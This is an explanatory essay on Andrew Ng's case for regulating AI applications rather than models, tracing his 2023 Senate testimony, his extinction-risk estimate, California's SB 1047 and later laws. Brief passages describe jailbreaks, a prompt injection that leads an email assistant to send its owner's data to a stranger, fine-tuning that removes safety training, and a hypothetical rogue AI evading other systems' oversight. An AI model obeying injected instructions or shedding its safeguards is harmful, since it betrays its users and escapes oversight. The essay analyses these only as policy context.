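# Andrew Ng's argument that AI rules should target applications, not technology

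## Ng's 2023 case for regulating uses of AI

Andrew Ng is a machine-learning researcher, teacher and investor who argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of artificial intelligence, not the general-purpose models behind them. He founded and led the Google Brain research team, was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu and co-founded the online-course company Coursera, according to the World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng* page. He now runs the investment firm AI Fund and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, whose newsletter, The Batch, carries his letters to readers.

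Ng argues that the law should put duties on companies that sell AI products rather than on companies that train the underlying models. There is usually a product, such as a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a program that scores loan applications, between the company that trains a large AI model and a person who is harmed. A legislature can put duties on the company that trains the model, the company that sells the product, or both. Ng made his case in parts through 2023 and presented it in full to the US Senate that December.

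### What Ng was answering

The year's dispute began on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

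Ng replied the following week in a letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023). He accepted that AI carries risks of bias, inaccurate output, job losses and concentrated power, but said he could not see how it would lead to extinction. He promised to ask people who thought it could. By the end of October he had done so, and he wrote in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023) that their arguments were "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and amounted to "it could happen". He was more worried about a proposal to require companies to get a government licence for large models, which he thought would stifle open-source development.

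President Biden's order of 30 October, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, imposed reporting duties, a milder measure than licensing. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or would after easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as substantially lowering the barrier to chemical or biological weapons for non-experts. Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria, these duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological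 sequences. A new administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Ng's newsletter approved of much of the order but objected in *White House Moves to Regulate AI* (2023) that "foundation models are the wrong focus".

The same disagreement nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing. The Act began as a set of rules for applications, graded by risk, and negotiators deadlocked in November over adding duties for foundation models. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) quoted Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, making an argument very close to Ng's: "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". Ng backed the French and German objection that month in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), and mentioned that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same distinction. Ng praised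 the Act's treatment of software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but objected to the "onerous reporting requirements" on developers of foundation models, including those who meant to give their code away.

Ng's allies did not want quite what he wanted. France, Germany and Italy wrote in a joint paper, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". But they also proposed a light duty on the technology itself, by requiring every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card giving its capabilities, its limits and, for example, its red-teaming results, with sanctions possible later for repeated breaches.

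### Motors and blenders

On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in the Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, on "doomsday scenarios". It was one of a series of closed-door sessions led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The other guests listed in Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) included Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon argued that coming general AI systems are different and that lawmakers could not rely on "the same playbook" they had used for fifty years, whereas Ng's submission defended that established approach.

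In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) begins by comparing AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the internet and the internal combustion engine. Electricity has so many uses that the question of what it is good for is almost too broad to answer. Ng argues that some people will use any such technology for nefarious purposes, but that these inventions have also produced some of the largest gains in human wellbeing, so the government should allow the benefits while limiting harmful applications.

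Ng then defines technology and applications, and the rest of his argument depends on this distinction. Engineers write software and train it on a large amount of data. The resulting system may be in a company's data centre, where staff can test and experiment on it but end users can't yet access it. At that stage it is technology, "essentially a piece of math" with many possible uses. It becomes an application once engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

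Ng illustrates the distinction with Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor, a technology used in applications such as blenders and electric cars. Nobody can say much about the risks of the motor itself, because it might end up in anything, but a regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender and write rules for it.

Ng next argues against the White House threshold by comparing AI models to motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower one a powerful blender, and he grants that the bigger motor can do more damage. But either could go into a dangerous medical device, drive machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone. Likewise, a small or large model can give bad medical advice, write disinformation or control weapons. He thinks calling large models inherently more dangerous makes no more sense than saying the same of large motors, and concludes that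 governments should regulate the devices and weapons rather than the motors.

This is a good argument against treating size as a measure of danger, but a weaker one against what Biden's order did. His officials defined the models that concerned them by capability, and used 10^26 operations as a stopgap for deciding who had to file reports. A crude threshold can be useful for that purpose even if it measures risk poorly. Ng also concedes that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, which implies that size carries some information about the worst case.

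### What he would regulate

Ng supports regulating several uses of AI. He wants medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe, and he wants underwriting software not to discriminate on protected characteristics. He also wants social media to respect free speech without exposing people to foreign disinformation campaigns.

Ng argues that regulatory duties should depend on the application and the number of people it serves. He points out that the US workplace-safety agency already requires more of large employers than of small ones, and that a chatbot company talking to 100 million people creates far more risk than a research project with 100 test users. Companies with 100 million users can also afford compliance staff. A start-up with 100 users would have little regulatory burden until it grew.

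Ng would require any company that delivers content to a large audience to make relevant information available to government agencies, academics and journalists. He points to social media, where outsiders found the problems through whistleblowers, journalists and luck. For years YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people watching, and even its own employees were not broadly aware that the system was amplifying hateful content. "I'm in favor of regulation, too," Ng had written in *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI* (2023), comparing the idea to the financial disclosures that stock-market rules require of listed companies. A large AI company might have to show, in aggregate, how much content of each kind it delivers to which groups of people.

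Ng's proposal and the White House order would both make big AI companies disclose information they would rather keep private, which narrows the dispute. The order covered training, security and test results, mostly before a model's public release, while Ng wants companies to report effects on an audience after release.

Reach is a useful measure of the harm a product could do to its audience, but not of the harm a single user could do with it. The first kind includes disinformation, unfair lending, and a chatbot that manipulates lonely people (an example Ng himself gives). For the second kind, a group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy of a capable model, and the service or program it uses might have very few other customers.

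### One in ten million

Much of the pressure to regulate models came from people worried about catastrophe, so Ng tried to estimate the probability of an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within the next 100 years. He used a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation made by breaking an event into steps, guessing the probability of each and multiplying those probabilities.

In the first step, one of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, perhaps because someone asked it to cut carbon emissions. Ng puts the chance of this at less than 0.1%. Next, the other leading systems fail to spot the rogue one and either raise the alarm or stop it, which he puts at less than 1%. Finally, the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons. He also puts this at less than 1%.

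0.1% × 1% × 1% = 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,000

At that rate per century, one would expect to wait about a billion years for this particular cause to finish humanity off.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the guessed inputs. If each factor is 10%, which is still far from certainty, the product is 1 in 1,000 per century. That is ten thousand times higher, and the expected wait falls to 100,000 years. Raising only the first factor to 10% gives 1 in 100,000 per century.

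Some of the support for the first factor comes from an experiment that Ng described a week after the forum in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). He gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, a software function that would supposedly start a global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were the biggest cause of them. Over numerous attempts with different wordings, GPT-4 never called the function and instead suggested ideas such as a publicity campaign about climate change. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but the estimate has to cover every leading system that anyone builds in a hundred years. If companies built a hundred of them and each had an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 9.5%.

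Multiplying the figures is also valid only if the second is the chance that other systems fail to respond *given* that one has already gone rogue, and the third is conditional on both earlier steps. If leading companies train their models in similar ways, the others may have the same fault as the first, and 1% would then be far too low for the second step.

Even with perfect inputs, the calculation would give the probability of only one route to extinction. The total risk covers every route, so it is at least as large as the risk from any one of them and may be much larger. Ng's route leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill on a vast scale. It also leaves out AI systems below the top rank, an assumption he acknowledges is debatable. To his credit, he presents the calculation as hypothetical, meant to show the method "rather than give a definitive answer", and asks Congress to fund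 agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make such estimates properly. But he also says he believes the risk of the scenario is "vanishingly small" regardless, and that belief rests on his judgement of the steps, with no added support from the multiplication.

The argument for rules on models does not depend on a risk of extinction. A biological attack that killed a million people would be reason enough, and Ng is more tentative about that risk. He observes that ChatGPT will tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think the same was true of bioweapons. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, he also cites Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which implies that if a tool speeds up a step that makes up 10% of the work, at least 90% of the work remains. That is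 true for someone who could have done every step anyway, but if an attacker is stuck on one step, help with it may determine whether the attack succeeds, however small a share of the work that step is.

Ng partly recognises this. He suspects that if AI did dramatically help such an attacker, it would be by exposing specialised procedures that were not publicly known, in which case there would be an argument for keeping such material out of training data. But that rule would regulate the technology, since it would bind a developer before any application existed, on the ground that no later rule would work as well.

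### The case for rules on models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published five months before the forum, was the fullest statement of the opposing case. Some of its two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Ng suspects large companies of talking up danger to burden their competitors. The paper called for safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences, for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argued that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would miss some of the most severe risks. Its three reasons for this view are a fair test of Ng's motor analogy.

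Developers do not know in advance everything their models can do. As companies add computing power and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but it is harder to dispute that users discover new capabilities after release. People found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do more than the same model without one. A motor manufacturer, by contrast, can print the horsepower on the casing, and customers will not discover years later that the motor has an unrelated ability. Ng's method of listing an application's risks and regulating accordingly assumes that someone can identify those risks.

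Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers hide instructions in ordinary text, so an email assistant reading a malicious message might send its owner's private data to a stranger. Ng's approach would hold the seller of the email assistant responsible. The seller should carry some responsibility, but the weakness is in the model, which a small firm renting access cannot repair, and it affects every other product built on that model. Contrary to Ng's fears for start-ups, Anderljung and colleagues conclude that dealing with such problems upstream makes it easier for smaller companies to build applications with confidence.

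AI models can also be copied. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and very little to run. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, and within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that the imitation fell short of the original. Thieves can also take a model before its developer releases it. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy the way a car maker can recall a motor, and a criminal who runs a copy at home will not register as an application provider.

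The motor analogy still holds for most of what Ng lists. Whether a loan program discriminates or a diagnostic tool works depends on the product and its setting, so a regulator who looked only at the underlying model would learn little. The white paper concedes that how harmful a model's output is "may depend almost entirely on context" that nobody can see during development. The same persuasive text, for example, could be used in a company newsletter or in propaganda. Small systems can be dangerous too. The paper cites a narrow drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for them. The paper leaves such narrow models to more targeted rules.

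Anderljung and colleagues see both strengths and weaknesses in a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, and a developer can check it before training starts. It also tends to apply to companies that can afford to comply, which is the same merit Ng claims for reach. But algorithms get more capability out of the same computation every year, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models. Someone could also take an open model just below the threshold and train it further until it passes. Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10^26 operations as one option but make no definite recommendation. They also warn that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

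Ng's motor analogy breaks down for models capable enough to be dangerous in one person's hands, and the line between technology and application is hard to find for such models. Ng counts a chat service as an application, which he defines as serving a particular purpose. But a general chatbot's purpose depends on what the user types next, so a regulator trying to list its risks faces the same difficulty that Ng says makes motors impossible to regulate. If a developer releases a model as a download, there may be no company between the developer and the user.

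The white paper instead draws a comparison with the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, assess their security and admit inspectors, whatever they intend to do with the material. These rules apply before the material is used because by then it would be too late. Whether a frontier model is more like a motor or a vial of anthrax depends on what it can do, and in 2023 even Anderljung and colleagues thought that no released model yet appeared to have capabilities as severe as those they feared. Ng's description fit the models of the day fairly well, but his opponents were writing rules for the next ones. They wanted testing and security in place while a model was still in the data centre and had no end user, when it would still be a piece of math under Ng's definition.

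## The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would put legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Ng had told the US Senate not to impose such duties. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*), and Ng campaigned against it all summer. Wiener amended it heavily in August, both houses passed the new version at the end of the month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because people on both sides often argued about wording that was later removed, this section starts with the text that reached the governor.

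### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million in computing. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, no existing model met both conditions in August 2024. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the bill itself set the dollar figure, which would rise only with inflation.

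Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If they spent more than $10 million but used less computation, their version counted as a "derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it. Those duties also extended to unmodified copies and to copies combined with other software. A version that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

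The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

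SB 1047 required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any sensitive parts removed. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and reports of safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it did not apply to copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

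The Attorney General could sue over a violation. If it hurt people, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

### Ng's objections and the August amendments

Ng's June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), attacked the "hazardous capability" provision in an earlier version of the bill. He argued that it could make the builder of a large model liable if someone else used the model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He said that motor makers facing such a law would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

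The early text gave him some grounds for this reading. It required developers to certify that a model would not enable a hazardous capability, even in other people's hands, according to a summary from The Information that Marcus quotes in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. A developer who could not certify this had to give yearly assurances about reducing the risks. In August Wiener replaced the duty to provide "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care", according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The change largely answered the objection, because a developer would now be liable for its own carelessness and not simply for a stranger's crime.

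Ng also argued that nobody can guarantee that a model won't be misused. Fine-tuning can remove an open model's safety training, and he knew of no defence against this. Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, including one that Anthropic researchers had published. He added in *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 2024) that a computer manufacturer cannot promise that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank.

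Ng was right about the technology, but the bill's final text did not require a guarantee. It did forbid releasing a model when an unreasonable risk remained, and his objection still applies to that rule. If a model is dangerous and anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards, the only reasonable precaution may be to keep its weights private, a problem the amendments did not address.

In his July letter, published in the newsletter issue *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (2024), Ng objected that the bill was too vague. The bill required developers to state, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms their model might cause, although leading researchers could not agree on what those were. It also required them to adopt protections "appropriate in light of the risks". Ng feared that a jury might decide years later,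 with hindsight, that honest precautions had been unreasonable.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, and Ng acknowledged in TIME that this and the dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad". The threat of prison had always been weaker than it sounded, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. But the final text still contains both phrases Ng complained about. It lists factors for judging reasonable care, such as how a developer's protocol compares with those of its peers, but does not specify how much testing is enough.

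Ng's last objection was to a proposed Frontier Model Division, whose five-person board could set standards, charge fees and change the threshold for fine-tuned models. He thought it would be easy to lobby and capture. The amendments dropped the Division but kept a nine-member board to approve the state's thresholds, auditing rules and guidance. Its members could have no financial interest in a company it regulated, and one seat was for the open-source community.

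The $10 million floor probably protected small teams better than any rule about board members, because the board could not lower it, even if lobbied. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original training run's computation, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. For a model just over the 10^26 line, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning was 30%, which hardly anybody would have reached.

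### A $600 million attack

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A criminal group spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uses the model's precise instructions to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The table shows what the developer would owe under the AI rules alone. Ordinary negligence law would apply in every case because the bill left other laws in place.

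| | Developer took reasonable care | Developer skipped the safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's reading of the early bill | Potentially liable for the damage | Potentially liable for the damage |
| Final text | Nothing, unless a court found the release itself an unreasonable risk | Up to $15 million for a first violation, plus possible damages |
| Rules on applications alone | Nothing | Nothing |

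The $15 million is 10% of the computing cost. Damages could have been much larger, as the text set no cap on them.

The $10 million exemption complicates the middle row. The criminals' version cost far too little to count as a derivative, so the developer's lawyers would argue that the harm came from a model outside the law. The Attorney General could reply that releasing the original model had "materially enabled" the attack, and that the developer's tests had to consider later modifications, which explicitly included fine-tuning. The wording gives some support to both arguments, so Ng's complaint that companies would need a lot of lawyers looks fair here.

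Rules on applications would do little in this case. No company sold the attackers a product, and their attack was already a crime. They probably could not pay $600 million, so most of the loss would fall on the grid operator, its insurers and its customers. A regulator could require better grid security, which would be worth doing anyway, but that would give the developer no new reason to test its model before publishing it. Only the bill's final text treats careful and careless developers differently.

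If the group had instead stolen $600 million by sending fraudulent emails, the bill probably would not have applied, because the emails would not have been an attack on critical infrastructure and people would have directed the fraud throughout.

### Three replies to Ng

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Ng's June letter within about a day. He accused Ng of leaving society to pay for disasters, as chemical factories once left others to deal with their waste. The comparison is loose, because a factory dumps its own waste, while a criminal would have to misuse the developer's model to cause the harm. Marcus's comparison with explosives is closer, because they have many legitimate uses and the law still regulates how companies make them and who can buy them. But Marcus also wrote that Ng wanted "an absolute free pass for AI", ignoring the rules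 on applications that Ng had been proposing for a year.

Wiener replied to critics of the bill in two long letters. In the first, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he pointed out that existing law already let people sue any AI developer, large or small. He described his bill as much narrower, since the Attorney General could sue only if a developer failed to test its model or reduce the risks and a catastrophe followed. This understated the bill's reach. Even the softened final text let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat, before any catastrophe, and it added new duties on top of existing liability.

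Wiener answered the charge that he was regulating the wrong thing more convincingly in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren. He listed other bills then before the legislature, on sexual deepfakes, election advertising, automated decisions and the labelling of AI-generated content. Ng's July letter had asked for a ban on deepfake pornography and for standard watermarks. "You can't do everything in one bill," Wiener told Goldman. A legislature can regulate both applications and models, so an argument for regulating applications is not in itself an argument against regulating models. Ng needed to show that SB 1047 would do more harm than good, and his main evidence was its effect on open models.

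Yoshua Bengio (2024) wrote in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place, that he was a lifelong supporter of open source, but not "no matter the circumstances". He cited an open model that people were using on a huge scale to produce child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. He expected complying with the bill to take real work for open models far more advanced than those of 2024.

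Bengio and Ng both expected the law to make some open releases harder. Ng saw this as damage to research and competition. Bengio thought a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide when a release was too risky. Which of them is right depends mainly on how dangerous the next open models will be, and neither could establish that in the summer of 2024.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

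Ng supported his claim that safety belongs to applications by citing two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a work deadline. An AI model writing the email never sees the malicious page, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Spam filters and lists of blocked sites are better places to stop the attack.

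They think the same problem arises with biology, because most questions a bioterrorist would ask are normal questions in synthetic biology. It also arises with disinformation, because someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model's refusals, but it supports less than Ng took from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety questions can't be answered by looking at the model alone, and they allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They want independent testers to probe new models to learn early what attackers will be able to do. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, though they know of no good legal way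 to enforce it.

They recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By that measure, they found that open models added little risk when used to find software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Marginal risk depends on context, as they say, but it also depends on the model. A more capable model can increase the danger even if the criminals, the spam filters and the power grid stay the same. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* takes the sensible middle position that some safeguards work best on the model and others on the product or its surroundings, and that someone has to work out which is which.

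### Compute as a first filter

SB 1047 used a training compute threshold to decide which models to regulate, a choice that researchers also debated. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

Part of her evidence is that small models were improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. She also cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run are equivalent to 5 to 20 times the original training compute, a gain that a count of training operations can miss entirely. She thought the White House's separate threshold for biological models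 had already failed, because one model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than earlier ones.

Hooker's comparisons mostly set new small models against old large ones. They show again that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute is useless for assessing this year's models. Ng could use her criticisms, but she still proposes regulating models, with a threshold that moves with each year's releases and a risk index that combines several measures.

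Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of her criticism. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it only to pick out the few models that regulators should examine more closely. As Anderljung and colleagues had noted, a developer can know compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it. They think tests of the model's capabilities should then decide most of the precautions. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that discrimination in hiring, for example, needs rules on the application.

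Their argument also shows a problem with Ng's preferred measure, the number of users. Regulators cannot use it to choose which models to test before release, because nobody can count a model's users until it is released.

SB 1047 followed this advice only in part. It used compute and cost to determine which models it covered, and many of its requirements depended on the risks a developer found. But a developer that found nothing dangerous in testing would still have needed to undergo yearly audits and submit yearly compliance statements.

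A fixed threshold can also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. The bill's $100 million cost condition would have slowed the growth in the number of models it covered. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26. They also report that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the bill's effective threshold would have risen at about that pace. The law would have covered fewer companies as a result, but more efficient models could have fallen below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists such efficiency gains among the main threats to rules of this kind.

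### Newsom's veto

Two of the governor's reasons are close to Ng's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also worried about holding back innovation. He mentioned that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI.

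Newsom did not adopt the rest of Ng's case. His veto message contains nothing about open source, perjury or liability for other people's misuse. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Ng celebrated the veto in *A victory for innovation and open source* and blamed bills like SB 1047 on "science fiction narratives", but Newsom had rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

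Newsom's best-known objection was that a law for the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. That is a good criticism of the threshold, and Ng had made a similar one in 2023. But a legislature could respond by lowering the threshold or replacing it with a test of what a model can do, and either change would bring more models under regulation. The objection supports regulating applications instead only if such rules would cover the dangerous small models. They would cover some, such as a faulty diagnostic program sold to hospitals, but they would miss a small toxin-designing model running on someone's home computer, as SB 1047 would have.

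## New laws and incidents, 2025 to 2026

After Newsom's veto, legislators in other states took up bills like SB 1047, and Ng came to support blocking many of them at once. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. A five-year compromise failed to win support in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Ng was disappointed that the moratorium failed.

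### The case for a pause

Ng's *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) argues that legislators are most likely to pass bad laws while a technology is new. Few people can check what companies say about it, so some companies exaggerate the dangers and lobby for rules that hamper open-source competitors. Ng thinks legislators learn over time, as the senators at the 2023 forum did, and he says the EU relaxed parts of its AI Act once regulators saw that some of its protections did not help. He argues that a pause would prevent bad state laws until the states understood the technology better. He concedes that a blanket ten-year pause was perhaps "a step too far", and suggests a pause of about two years, covering only the most problematic proposals.

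One of the proposals Ng had in mind was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which had passed the legislature in June. He thought its demands on model builders were ambiguous and unreasonable, and that it would hamper open source without making anyone much safer. He preferred Texas's bill. It had begun with many of SB 1047's faults, he wrote, but legislators narrowed it to specific areas of application and put more of the burden on government agencies than on companies.

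Texas is a weak example for Ng's case for a moratorium, because its legislators narrowed the bill without one. California's governor had also vetoed SB 1047 without one. Ng made a better argument in a later letter, where he pointed out that one state's bad law could hold back AI development in all fifty.

The main objection to the moratorium was that it would also have blocked the kind of law Ng supports. The House version covered state rules on AI systems and automated decisions as well as on models. GW Regulatory Studies Center cites Colorado's law on high-risk uses of AI in employment, healthcare and housing, and Tennessee's law against cloning musicians' voices, both of which regulate applications. When Republicans in Congress revived the idea that autumn, 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State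 Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) lists the harms they cited: scams, chatbots that feed delusions and products that behave inappropriately with children.

Ng's shorter moratorium could avoid this problem only if Congress wrote his distinction between technology and applications into the statute and courts could apply it. He did not propose any wording.

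He also complained that companies would struggle with a patchwork of state laws. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs manage with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies but less so for a ten-person start-up, so its strength depends largely on which companies the state laws cover.

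### What legislators enacted

The laws that passed are milder than SB 1047, and the two American laws on frontier models leave most start-ups alone.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Listed harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, and AI use by state agencies | Do not build or offer AI for those purposes; agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since January 2026 |
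| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on terms close to California's | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
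| EU AI Act, rules for models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for the riskiest, test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report incidents | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and penalises them by up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish, lie or break their own rules. It does not ban the release of any model, whereas the version of RAISE that Ng attacked would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the rest close to SB 53.

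Both laws are closer to Ng's ideas than he might have expected in July 2025. He had called for mandatory transparency, with larger companies disclosing more, and the $500 million revenue threshold serves much the same purpose as his threshold of 100 million users. The remaining disagreement, which he also had with Biden's order, is over whether companies should disclose a product's effects or a model's risks.

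The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and separate rules for general-purpose models. Among the dangers of the most capable models, one paragraph of the Act's preamble lists both help with weapons and cyberattacks, which Ng takes seriously, and loss of human control, which he calls science fiction (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

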